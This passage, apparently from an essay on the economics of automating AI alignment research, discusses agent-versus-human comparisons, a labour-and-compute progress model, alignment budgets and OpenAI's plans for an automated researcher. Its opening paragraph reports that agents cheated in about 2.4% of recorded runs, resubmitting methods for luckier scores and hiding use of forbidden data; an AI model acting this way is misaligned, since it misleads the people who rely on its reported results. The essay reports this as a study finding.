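Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents in two ways. The people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Someone also has to catch cheating, which occurred in about 2.4% of the 1,601 recorded runs and included resubmitting the same method to get a luckier score and hiding the use of forbidden data.

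The faults were also ones that existing tests could measure. Work on such faults is mostly product alignment, which would have been the easiest way for the example team to fill its gap. If a few engineers and some agents can do it, a company has less reason to employ 100 alignment researchers for the sake of its products. The people who remained would work on the problems that are hard to measure and have the least immediate commercial value, such as overseeing a model more capable than they are.

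Cheaper research does not have to mean a smaller budget. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

*progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45*

where labour includes work by people and by AI. Suppose AI makes each researcher four times as productive at no extra cost. If every further bit of progress is still worth as much to the company, it should also use four times as much computing, because its researchers now have more ideas worth testing. The example team's computing would grow from $100 million to $400 million a year. But if the company only wants the same amount of progress as before, it can get it for about $93 million in total, less than half of the team's old budget.

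Capability research is closer to the first case, because better models increase sales. Alignment research is closer to the second if the company is trying to meet a fixed standard at the lowest cost. Automation could then increase the capability budget and shrink the alignment budget, even if the company did the same amount of alignment research.

The team's old output would cost $93 million, less than the $108 million middle estimate of its option value. That would help a company without excess profits, but the option might also lose value, because rivals could use the same agents to catch up and reduce the advantage of being ready early.

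OpenAI expects the automation to go much further. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, and hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It adds that such a system could also do alignment research. For now, people at OpenAI set the research priorities, so managers will decide how many automated researchers work on alignment and how many on the next model.
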